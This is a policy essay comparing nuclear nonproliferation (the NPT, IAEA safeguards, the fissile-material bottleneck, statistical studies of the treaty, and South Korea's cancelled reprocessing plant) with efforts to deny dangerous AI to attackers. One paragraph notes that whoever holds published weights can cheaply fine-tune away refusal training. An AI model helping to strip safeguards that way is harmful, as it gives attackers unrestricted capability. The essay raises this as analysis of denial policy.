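# What nuclear nonproliferation achieved, and whether AI could be denied in the same way

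## What denial means for nuclear weapons and for AI

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to countries that do not have them. It relies on a treaty in force since 1970, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and rules that exporting states apply to nuclear goods. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The first five had tested a weapon before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the number of nuclear-armed countries has grown by at most four since then.

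Does this slow spread show that dangerous AI could be kept from attackers? Some people think so. If governments could keep the bomb away from most of the countries able to build one, perhaps governments and companies could also keep the most capable AI away from people who would use it to break into computer networks or plan a terrorist attack. Spelled out, the reasoning needs three claims:

1. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty came into force.
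2. Deliberate efforts to withhold the means of making them are a large part of the reason.
3. Those efforts worked because of conditions that also hold for AI.

The countries that have nuclear weapons are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether policy explains the number, because a country without a bomb may never have wanted one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* reports that most experts credit the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, while others think people overrate its influence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, goes further and holds that without the treaty many more countries would probably have built weapons after 1970. That can't be verified, and even if it is right, it doesn't show whether AI could be denied in the same way, since the policy's success may have depended on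 the properties of uranium and plutonium.

### Denial, defence and deterrence

Denial means keeping a dangerous capability out of an actor's hands. Defence accepts that the actor has the capability and tries to make the attack fail or do less harm, as a missile interceptor does against a warhead or a software patch against a hacking tool. Deterrence accepts it too, but works on the decision to attack, usually through a threat of retaliation or punishment. (Strategists also speak of "deterrence by denial", by which they mean convincing an enemy that an attack would fail. That is a different use of the word.)

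Real policies mix these, which makes the nuclear record harder to interpret. The United States has promised nuclear protection to Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO. The promise deters those countries' enemies. It also gives the protected countries less reason to build their own bombs, so it slows the spread of weapons without withholding anything. Anyone who counts Japan as a success for denial would have to show that Japan lacks a bomb because it could not get one, and not because American protection made it less interested in having one.

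Denial is most appealing where deterrence and defence are weak. Deterrence needs an attacker whom the victim can identify and who fears the response. Unlike a government, an anonymous group may have no territory or army to lose. Defence has to protect every target the attacker might choose. So if a small group could do great harm with an AI system, denying the group access seems the obvious answer.

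This is also where the nuclear treaty is least useful as a precedent. It binds states, and as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, it does not address the possibility that non-state groups might acquire weapons. That gap matters less for nuclear weapons because hardly anyone but a state has the industrial resources to make the material for a bomb. A policy that stops states from making it therefore also keeps nearly everyone else from getting it, except by theft. The same holds for AI only if the dangerous capability stays as expensive as a national industrial project.

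Denial can also be partial. Delaying a weapons programme by ten years does not prevent it, but in that time the government may fall or change its mind. With AI, a delay could give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone uses the time.

### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atomic nuclei split when slow neutrons strike them, releasing more neutrons that can split other nuclei. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* names uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the two most important kinds. In weapons policy, the term refers to highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and to plutonium separated from used reactor fuel.

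Neither uranium nor plutonium is found in nature in a form usable for weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and plutonium for weapons normally comes from reprocessing, which separates it from uranium that has been in a reactor. The other route to weapons material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Reprocessing and enrichment both require large, specialised plants that are expensive, take years to build and depend on equipment that few companies make.

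Most other things a weapons programme needs are far more widespread. The basic physics has been public for decades, and engineers and machine tools have countless ordinary uses, so no exporter could withhold them all. But a country cannot build a bomb without fissile material, so governments that want to prevent one can concentrate on a small number of plants and a short list of materials. Fissile material is also a physical substance, which means that inspectors can weigh it and seal its container, and that a country that gives some away has less left.

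The weak point is that civilian industry uses the same plants. According to Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service, former IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei saw an "Achilles' heel" here, because the technical gap between enriching uranium for civilian use and for a weapon is relatively small. A country can legally build an enrichment plant and decide later whether to use it for weapons.

Inspectors therefore need a threshold for how much missing material should alarm them. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for processing losses. The agency's table, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces, sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which would need further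 enrichment, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

The IAEA combines these numbers with a goal of timely detection to work out how often inspectors must visit each kind of facility, so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between two visits (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Critics think the numbers are too high. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If a state could build a weapon from less than 8 kilograms, it could in principle take enough for one while staying under the amount the agency plans its inspections around.

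The agency seems not to have lowered the figure mostly because of money. Moore estimates that a cut to 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often, from an agency he describes as chronically short of funds, and says that member states treat the matter as a political one. The gap is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because inspectors take a 5-kilogram loss seriously if they find one, but the agency has not designed its schedule to be confident of catching so small a loss in time. Still, the nuclear system's most basic number is partly a budget decision, so nuclear inspection is not quite the exact science that some people say AI regulation ought to copy.

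### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides the world by date. In the text that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the two groups take on different duties:

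- **Article I.** The five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- **Article II.** The others promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- **Article III.** The non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. "Safeguards" in this setting means accounting, measurement, cameras, seals and inspections.
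- **Article IV.** All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it as fully as possible.
- **Article VI.** All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb agree not to acquire it and let inspectors in. In return, they get access to civilian technology and a promise that the armed states will work towards disarming. The non-nuclear states' obligation is much firmer. Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted plutonium, but Article VI requires only negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline and nobody to verify compliance. Many non-nuclear states complain that the five recognised nuclear states have not kept their side, and critics call the 1967 cut-off for that status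 arbitrary. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the nine armed states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian.

Safeguards are the second part of the system. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they work. Each state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared facilities, measure the material, compare the buildings' layout with the plans and install surveillance equipment. To find secret facilities, the IAEA has to rely on its own limited information and on tips from national intelligence services. It can then investigate suspect sites. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,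 shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

Inspectors work under two kinds of legal agreement. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind under the NPT, covers all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice it was designed to check declared sites, a limitation that Iraq exposed. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA has offered since 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can also look for hidden sites. Under either agreement, inspectors can detect and report a diversion but cannot physically prevent it, and other governments must then decide what to do.

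Supplier rules make up the rest. Article III of the NPT bars parties from providing fissile material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. This covers purpose-made nuclear equipment but not ordinary industrial goods that are also useful in a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common rules for both kinds of goods, was formed after the treaty in response to a case the treaty had not prevented. Supplier rules matter especially for countries that refuse to join the NPT, because the treaty does not bind them but they may still need to buy parts that only a few foreign firms make.

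### Who is inside the treaty and who is outside

Nearly every country is a party to the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts 191 and the Council on Foreign Relations counts 190. The difference is North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Some official lists have never recorded its departure. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never signed. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has no known interest in nuclear weapons. The other three have them, and could join only by giving them up, because none had exploded a device before 1967. These three and North Korea are the only countries besides the original five that now have nuclear weapons, and all four are outside the treaty.

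Membership of the inspection system is nearly as wide, but some states have accepted less inspection than others. The IAEA counted 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that at the end of 2024 the only states without nuclear weapons that lacked a comprehensive agreement were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Another 47 had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. Those 47 matter more because inspectors there have weaker rights to search for what a government has not declared.

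Article X also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has used this provision, but Iran may become the second. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, its parliament began to discuss leaving, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on 13 November. Ten days later Ebrahim Azizi, head of the parliament's national security commission, said that members had drafted and registered withdrawal bills and would pass one urgently once the leadership decided on it. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg relayed his statement in *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, including his insistence that the decision belongs to the highest level of the state. Iran was still a party to the treaty at that point.

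In May 2026, the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time running. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran. The treaty stays in force because its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 and its duties do not depend on an agreed conference text. It is less certain whether a treaty can keep its authority for long while its members cannot agree on a statement about it.

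### What an AI denial policy could withhold

Nobody has built a comparable system for AI. Working out what such a system would keep from people requires some idea of how developers make AI models and how people use them.

A modern AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and has the program predict the next piece of a text. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After trillions of pieces of text, the weights have values that let the program answer questions and write working software. The developer then usually trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

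The work involved is enormous, and people in the field call it compute. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each piece of text. For an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text, that gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for this training run, and ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. An actor who cannot assemble thousands of them cannot train a model of this size in any useful time, which is why there is interest in withholding chips. A government can restrict the sale of chips, or it can require developers to get permission for large training runs.

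Baker studies agreements of the latter kind and argues that, with substantial preparation, states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying them to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. His conclusion covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. He adds two conditions. If a rule applies above some threshold of compute, regulators would have to keep revising the threshold, because better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Countries outside the agreement would have to be cautious or too far behind to matter, or somebody would have to deter or block them.

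Once training is over, the **weights** are a file. At two bytes per weight, the imaginary model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run it, a computer loads the weights and calculates an answer piece by piece, using roughly two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, for each piece. Training took as much arithmetic as writing 30 trillion pieces of output. Someone who obtains the file doesn't have to repeat the training and needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory, which for this model would be a handful.

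A developer can withhold a model's weights by guarding them against theft and not publishing them. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. There are good reasons to do this, since researchers can study the models, and companies can adapt them and run them without sending private data to a supplier. But releasing weights makes denial difficult because the release is permanent. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory by transferring them to Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, whereas a person who sends back a copied file still has it.

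Refusal training also does not protect a published model very well. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, so anyone who has the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The result is unrestricted AI, a capable system without the protections that would make it turn down harmful tasks. The main purpose of a denial policy would be to keep such systems from attackers.

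The remaining thing to withhold is **access** to a running model. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can check who the users are, screen their requests and close accounts that look suspicious. It can also allow a hospital or a security firm to do things that it forbids to the general public. This somewhat resembles Article IV of the NPT, in that people get the benefits of a technology under supervision without holding the dangerous part themselves. It also has a similar weakness, because an engineer who wants to repair a software flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask about it in identical words.

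Control over access also depends on every other holder of a comparable model. An attacker whom one company turns away can try a competitor with laxer rules. If someone has published the weights of an equally capable model, the attacker can download them without any company's permission.

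## How far nuclear weapons spread, and how much the treaty explains

The number of nuclear-armed countries looks small mainly because people once expected it to be much larger. In 1957 US intelligence analysts listed ten leading candidates for the bomb, including Canada, Japan and Sweden. They thought Sweden would probably have its first weapons in about 1961 and Japan would probably seek a weapons programme within a decade, according to *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010). None of the three has built a nuclear weapon.

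President Kennedy's forecast of March 1963 is more famous, but people usually leave out its condition. Asked whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban agreement with the Soviet Union, Kennedy said he still had some hope but was haunted by the prospect of failure (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Unless the talks succeeded, he said, "there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

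Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen without one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, but it still allowed underground tests, so it is debatable whether his condition of no ban was met. Either way, his forecast was too high. Six countries probably had nuclear weapons in 1970, and seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test counts.

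The NPT came into force only in March 1970, so it can hardly explain why there were six nuclear powers that year rather than ten. American diplomacy and the treaty negotiations may have discouraged some governments in the 1960s, but most of the treaty's machinery did not exist yet.

Even so, the treaty's defenders often cite Kennedy's warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The NPT Turns 45* (2013) notes that it did not come true and gives the treaty much of the credit, though not all. This argument works only if the forecast was a good estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. The early forecasters seem to have paid more attention to which countries could build a bomb than to which wanted to, and if so, they would have overestimated the spread under any policy.

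### Who acquired weapons and who stopped

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, still count nine nuclear-armed states. Five of them are the ones the treaty recognises. The other four, together with South Africa, acquired their weapons later:

| Country | When it acquired weapons | Relation to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Around 1967, though it has never confirmed having any | Never signed |
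| India | First test in 1974, further tests in 1998 | Never signed |
| South Africa | Around 1980; dismantled them by 1991 | Joined in 1991 |
| Pakistan | Probably the late 1980s; first tests in 1998 | Never signed |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1970, and one of them gave them up. McDonnell classes all five countries in the table as having developed their weapons outside the treaty. *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sauerteig, 2019) points out that North Korea started its programme while it was still a member, so McDonnell's classification makes the treaty look slightly better than it should.

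Countries that stopped short are harder to count, because governments hide such work and seldom announce that they have dropped it. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that some 31 countries have at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme since the late 1930s. Sixteen of them launched a programme, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nuclear powers and South Africa. (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and did not build any.)

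That leaves 21 countries that explored getting the bomb and have not acquired it. Fifteen of them never launched a programme, and six launched one but did not get a weapon from it. Governments that launched a programme therefore succeeded more often than they failed, by ten to six. This is slight evidence against the idea that denial was the main limit on the spread of weapons, because withholding materials would probably produce many failed programmes. But a government that expects suppliers to cut it off may decide not to start. Six of the ten successes also came before the treaty was in force, so they are little guide to how well the later system worked.

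These figures are also less certain than they look, because it is rarely obvious when a study by a few physicists becomes a weapons programme. Bleek lists plausible alternative codings and notes where other scholars disagree with his.

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then destroyed all of them. Its apartheid government stayed out of the treaty, enriched uranium in its own plant and completed six bombs by the end of the 1980s. It did this under an international arms embargo, while its army was fighting Cuban troops in Angola. F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after he became president in 1989. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons, but de Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked the production records for missing weapons or uranium.

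Denial failed to stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons. The government's reasons for giving them up are less clear. The war in Angola had wound down, the Soviet threat had faded, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Some people also suspect that it did not want to hand the bombs to a black-majority government. Outside pressure through sanctions may well have contributed. But South Africa joined the treaty only after it had dismantled its weapons. A researcher who looked only at a list of members might credit the treaty for the country's lack of weapons.

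### Whether the treaty restrains its members

Sceptics think that South Africa's sequence is typical, and that countries usually forgo nuclear weapons before they join the treaty. This would produce what researchers call a selection effect, which can make the treaty look extremely effective even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Imagine that 100 countries could build a bomb, and that the 20 that want one will build it whether or not they join. If 78 of the other 80 join, and 5 of the 20 join to get civilian technology, then 5 of the 83 members (6 percent) will build weapons, compared with 15 of the 17 non-members (88 percent).

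The political scientists Richard Betts and Jacques Hymans have made two of the best-known versions of this argument. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay by R. Daniel Bressler for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Betts held the treaty to be an effect of nonproliferation, not a cause of it. Hymans argued that if the treaty had been holding back many would-be nuclear powers, far more countries should have built weapons before most of the world had joined. He thinks few leaders have ever wanted the bomb, and that those who did were mostly an unusual kind of nationalist, driven by both fear and pride.

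Etel Solingen studied nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. She found that most of those that stayed non-nuclear, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had decided to do so before they ratified the treaty. She also noted that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued nuclear weapons while they were already members. It therefore seemed to her that the treaty had not produced the restraint or prevented the violations.

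There is some direct evidence that countries sort themselves in this way. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries joined the treaty between 1968 and 2000, and Potter considers their work arguably the most careful of its kind. Countries in safe neighbourhoods joined relatively quickly, as did countries that would have found a bomb technically or economically difficult. Countries that gave up more by joining tended to join late. The early refusers also fit this pattern. The history site Bunk lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as countries with active weapons programmes that stayed out at first, and calls the treaty of those years "more signal than barrier".

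Potter is not fully persuaded by Hymans and Solingen, whose arguments rest on 13 countries between them. He also doubts that these are the right countries to test whether the treaty made a difference in borderline cases. A country's decision against the bomb in 1965 isn't evidence of how the treaty affected a country that was undecided in 1985. And even if a government had no interest in weapons when it joined the treaty, a later government might.

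This last point is probably the best reason to doubt that selection explains everything. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, observes that giving up nuclear weapons by law is risky for every state, because none can predict the threats it will face over the long term. The promise also outlasts the government that made it. A later leader who wants the weapons has to pursue them in secret or leave the treaty, and expelling the inspectors would reveal his plans.

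Membership can also change a country's internal politics. Power companies that depend on foreign fuel and parts have a reason to oppose a weapons programme that would cut them off from their suppliers. According to research by Maria Rost Rublee, Japan and Egypt came to have officials and budgets devoted to the treaty, which made their commitment to it harder to abandon. Solingen, who studied some of the same countries, thinks economic calculation mattered more.

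Bressler thinks the treaty has at least made proliferation "harder to do and easier to stop". He notes that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that North Korea left three years before its first test. His evidence on detection is good. In several cases, inspectors uncovered or confirmed information that other governments then acted on. He admits he has much less evidence of how many governments were deterred by the risk of being caught, because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start.

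The treaty may be useful simply because it separates countries that join from those that refuse. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, treat this as part of the treaty's purpose, since a refusal to join, such as India's, can reveal that a government wants to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. That would help a policy of denial even if membership restrained nobody, because exporters and intelligence services would know whom to watch. But whether a country joins is a crude signal, since Argentina and Brazil refused for years and never built a weapon, while Iraq and Libya joined and secretly tried to build one.

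### What the statistics can establish

Many researchers have tried to use statistics to separate the treaty's effect from the intentions of the countries that joined it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies, of which six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Some of the disagreement may be about which stage of a programme the treaty affects. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and that the spread of technology the treaty encourages offset this benefit. In an earlier analysis, Bleek found that signing made no difference to whether a country started a programme, but that members that started one were less likely to finish it. If Bleek is right, this is better evidence for denial than a general association between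 membership and restraint, because it is the pattern we would expect if inspections and supplier rules obstructed governments that wanted the bomb. But the finding rests on very few cases, since hardly any programmes have begun and then failed.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2016) is the most serious attempt to deal with the selection effect. It covers 1970 to 2000 and treats each country in each year as a separate observation. Countries that joined the treaty already differed from those that did not, so simply comparing the two groups would repeat the error in the imaginary example above.

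To get round this, Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it already was to bind itself. They used this and other characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT. Then they matched observations of members with observations of non-members that were similar on these measures. If the matching is good enough, the remaining difference between the two groups should come from the treaty.

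In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, so membership cut the chance to about a sixth. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to overturn this finding.

The most obvious such factor is a secret wish for nuclear weapons. A government that wants them is more likely to stay out of the treaty and much more likely to try to build them. Its record on other treaties reveals only part of this wish, because the same government might still sign conventions on shipping or the environment. A hidden factor that strong is quite plausible, since wanting nuclear weapons is probably the strongest predictor of seeking them. The treaty's true effect is therefore probably smaller than sixfold, although nobody can say by how much.

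Bressler's second essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* (CSIS), argues that more data might not solve the problem. Researchers cannot observe a world in which the treaty never existed. The next best thing would be for countries to have been assigned to the treaty almost at random, but governments chose whether to join. Some joined with no interest in weapons. Others wanted weapons but joined because of pressure or the offer of civilian technology, and inspections then hindered them. Both kinds of country appear in the data as members without a bomb, and both have good reason to claim that they never wanted one.

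He borrows a term for this from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who call questions that no analysis of the available data could answer "fundamentally unidentified". He also worries about the data, because so few countries have acquired weapons that reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's result. Still, he calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, and considers it strong evidence if the hidden factors are limited. He leaves open whether a cleverer technique, or close study of individual countries, could do better.

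A narrower line of research examines whether members are more likely to comply with the treaty when other members do. Kaplow (2014) tested this with data on violations and found strong support for it. His later chapter *Compliance*, in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), reports the same pattern, with members becoming more likely to comply after years with few violations and more likely to cheat when cheating looks widespread. He also finds this logic in Japan's periodic reconsideration of nuclear weapons.

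If every member had joined because it had no interest in the bomb, other countries' cheating should not have affected its behavior. Kaplow's result therefore suggests that some members' restraint depended on others' compliance, and that the treaty helped to maintain that restraint. However, a dangerous decade might have pushed several governments towards weapons at once, without any of them reacting to the others' violations. The result also rests on few violators, since no more than six members sought weapons at any one time.

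But if Kaplow is right, the treaty works largely by reassurance, since a government that trusts its neighbours to stay non-nuclear has less need for a bomb of its own. This is a real benefit, but it is not denial, because nobody has withheld anything. An estimate of the treaty's total effect, such as Fuhrmann and Lupu's, includes reassurance along with inspections, supplier rules and threats, so even a perfect estimate would not show how much of the restraint came from denying countries the means to make weapons.

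### Unable, under pressure or not interested

A country may lack nuclear weapons because it could not build them, because others pressed it to stop, or because it did not want them. A count of nuclear powers does not distinguish between these reasons.

A country's inability to build a bomb is the most direct evidence that denial worked, provided that someone's policy contributed to it. A poor country without an electronics industry could not have built a bomb in 1975, whatever exporters did. A richer country might have built one if a foreign firm had been free to sell it the right pumps, so export controls mattered only in the second case. The first case still shows that fissile material was a bottleneck, and controls could not have worked without one.

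Pressure also counts, because it is applied to governments that want the bomb or are seriously considering it. An ally may threaten to withdraw its troops, a supplier may cut off reactor fuel, or an enemy may bomb the plant. In each case, outsiders keep the country from getting a weapon it might otherwise have built. Pressure also depends on some of the same facts as export controls, since a threat can arrive in time only if the programme takes years and other governments can find out about it.

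Lack of interest is different. Governments have had many reasons for not wanting nuclear weapons. Solingen finds that ruling coalitions that depend on trade and foreign investment are less likely to start a programme, and a promise of protection from a nuclear-armed ally may have reduced the need for one in some countries. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt emphasise changing ideas of proper conduct. They found that the share of the world's states engaged in nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960, and link the fall partly to a UN resolution of 1961 that called for an agreement against further spread. (The number of states was rising quickly at the time, which would have lowered the share anyway.)

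Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus all gave up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union, but Potter's study of their decisions shows that their reasons differed. Ukraine's leaders feared economic collapse and the loss of Crimea more than a foreign attack, and they understood that keeping the weapons would endanger their access to foreign money and technology. Kazakhstan's leaders were in less of a hurry to disarm and saw the weapons as bargaining chips, but they accepted the American argument that their civilian nuclear industry depended on giving them up. Belarus's head of state, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons immoral and unnecessary. Outside pressure and inducements therefore explain much of Ukraine's decision but very little of Belarus's. Potter found that the treaty was a secondary influence in all three countries.

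Belarus is not evidence that denial works, because its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, did not want nuclear weapons. Most of the treaty's more than 180 non-nuclear members may never have wanted them either. Their restraint cannot show whether denial would have stopped them if they had tried to get the bomb.

An AI denial policy is meant to stop people who want to use AI to do harm, so a nuclear record made up largely of countries that were not interested in nuclear weapons would be a poor guide to stopping them. The useful evidence comes from the much smaller number of governments that wanted nuclear weapons, or came close to wanting them, and met resistance.

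## How allied pressure stopped Taiwan and South Korea

South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb while relying on the United States for their defence, and both stopped under American pressure. They are probably the clearest cases of outsiders ending a nuclear weapons programme without a war. Many of the American cables and memos are now public, and they show how much Washington knew and what it was careful not to threaten.

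### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung-hee wanted a nuclear option mainly because he doubted that the Americans would stay. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops in South Korea. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) cites research that treats Nixon's decision as a major catalyst for Park's decision to seek a nuclear option. The fall of South Vietnam in 1975 made American promises look even weaker.

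*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) uses a 1978 CIA report to describe Project 890, South Korea's weapons work. One physicist and an explosives technician had worked on a design since 1972, and Park authorised a proper effort in December 1974. The warhead group grew to about fifty people, but the CIA thought they squabbled, lacked technical skill and made little progress.

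South Korea also needed plutonium to build a bomb. In January 1972 it approached American and Japanese companies for reprocessing technology, but American opposition blocked the effort. It turned to France that May, and in April 1975 it signed a contract with the French firm SGN for a small reprocessing plant (Choi and Lee 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). Korean officials said the plant was for study and training. An American official told South Korea's ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, two and a half times what the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity". The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

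American officials knew about the plan before anyone had signed the contract for the plant, and years before the plant could have produced anything. By July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul suspected that senior defence planners wanted a bomb. That November, aides to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reported that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered one built by 1977, and a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating the sale of the plant. The Americans found out partly because Park talked about the plan, and partly because he had to buy the plant abroad, from another American ally.

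The United States and Canada began by using South Korea's planned nuclear purchases as leverage. Canada broke off talks on a research reactor of the type India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. It also refused to sell South Korea a power reactor unless it joined the NPT, and South Korea ratified the treaty in the spring of 1975. Washington then got Seoul to accept an American veto over reprocessing any fuel from US-supplied reactors, which would have left the French plant short of fuel to reprocess.

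Ambassador Richard Sneider asked the South Koreans to cancel the plant altogether, and they refused in September and again in October. They reasonably asked why Washington was singling them out when Japan was buying a much larger plant from the French. The Americans' main reply was that South Korea, unlike Japan, faced North Korea across a military frontier.

Habib and Lord (1975) then proposed a sharper threat in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Kissinger dated 18 November. Washington would tell Seoul that if South Korea went ahead with reprocessing, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for the Kori-2 nuclear power reactor, and future nuclear cooperation would be at risk. The plan did not include breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade or threatening the alliance.

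Habib and Lord thought that Seoul was partly bluffing and that it expected Washington to back down. But the relevant congressional committees had already warned that they would probably refuse the credits unless Seoul cancelled the plant. That made the threat over credits hard to dismiss, and it meant that Kissinger could not simply have let the matter drop.

The two officials also saw a weakness in their plan, because the United States would have less leverage if South Korea could buy elsewhere. French companies were already discussing reactor sales with the Koreans. A French representative had told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing and that France would accept a cancellation if someone compensated the firm. But France's atomic energy commission wanted the export, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing did not want to appear to cancel it on American orders. However,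 he wanted American help with ballistic missiles and computers. Choi and Lee find that by December he was delaying approval of the project, and that South Korea gave up once it realised France would not deliver.

Seoul cancelled its purchase of the French reprocessing plant in January 1976. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Choi and Lee's evidence suggests that denial and pressure worked together, since France withheld the plant while the United States threatened South Korea. Either might have failed alone. If France had been willing to sell, Park could have accepted the American penalties and still obtained plutonium.

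### What replaced the bomb

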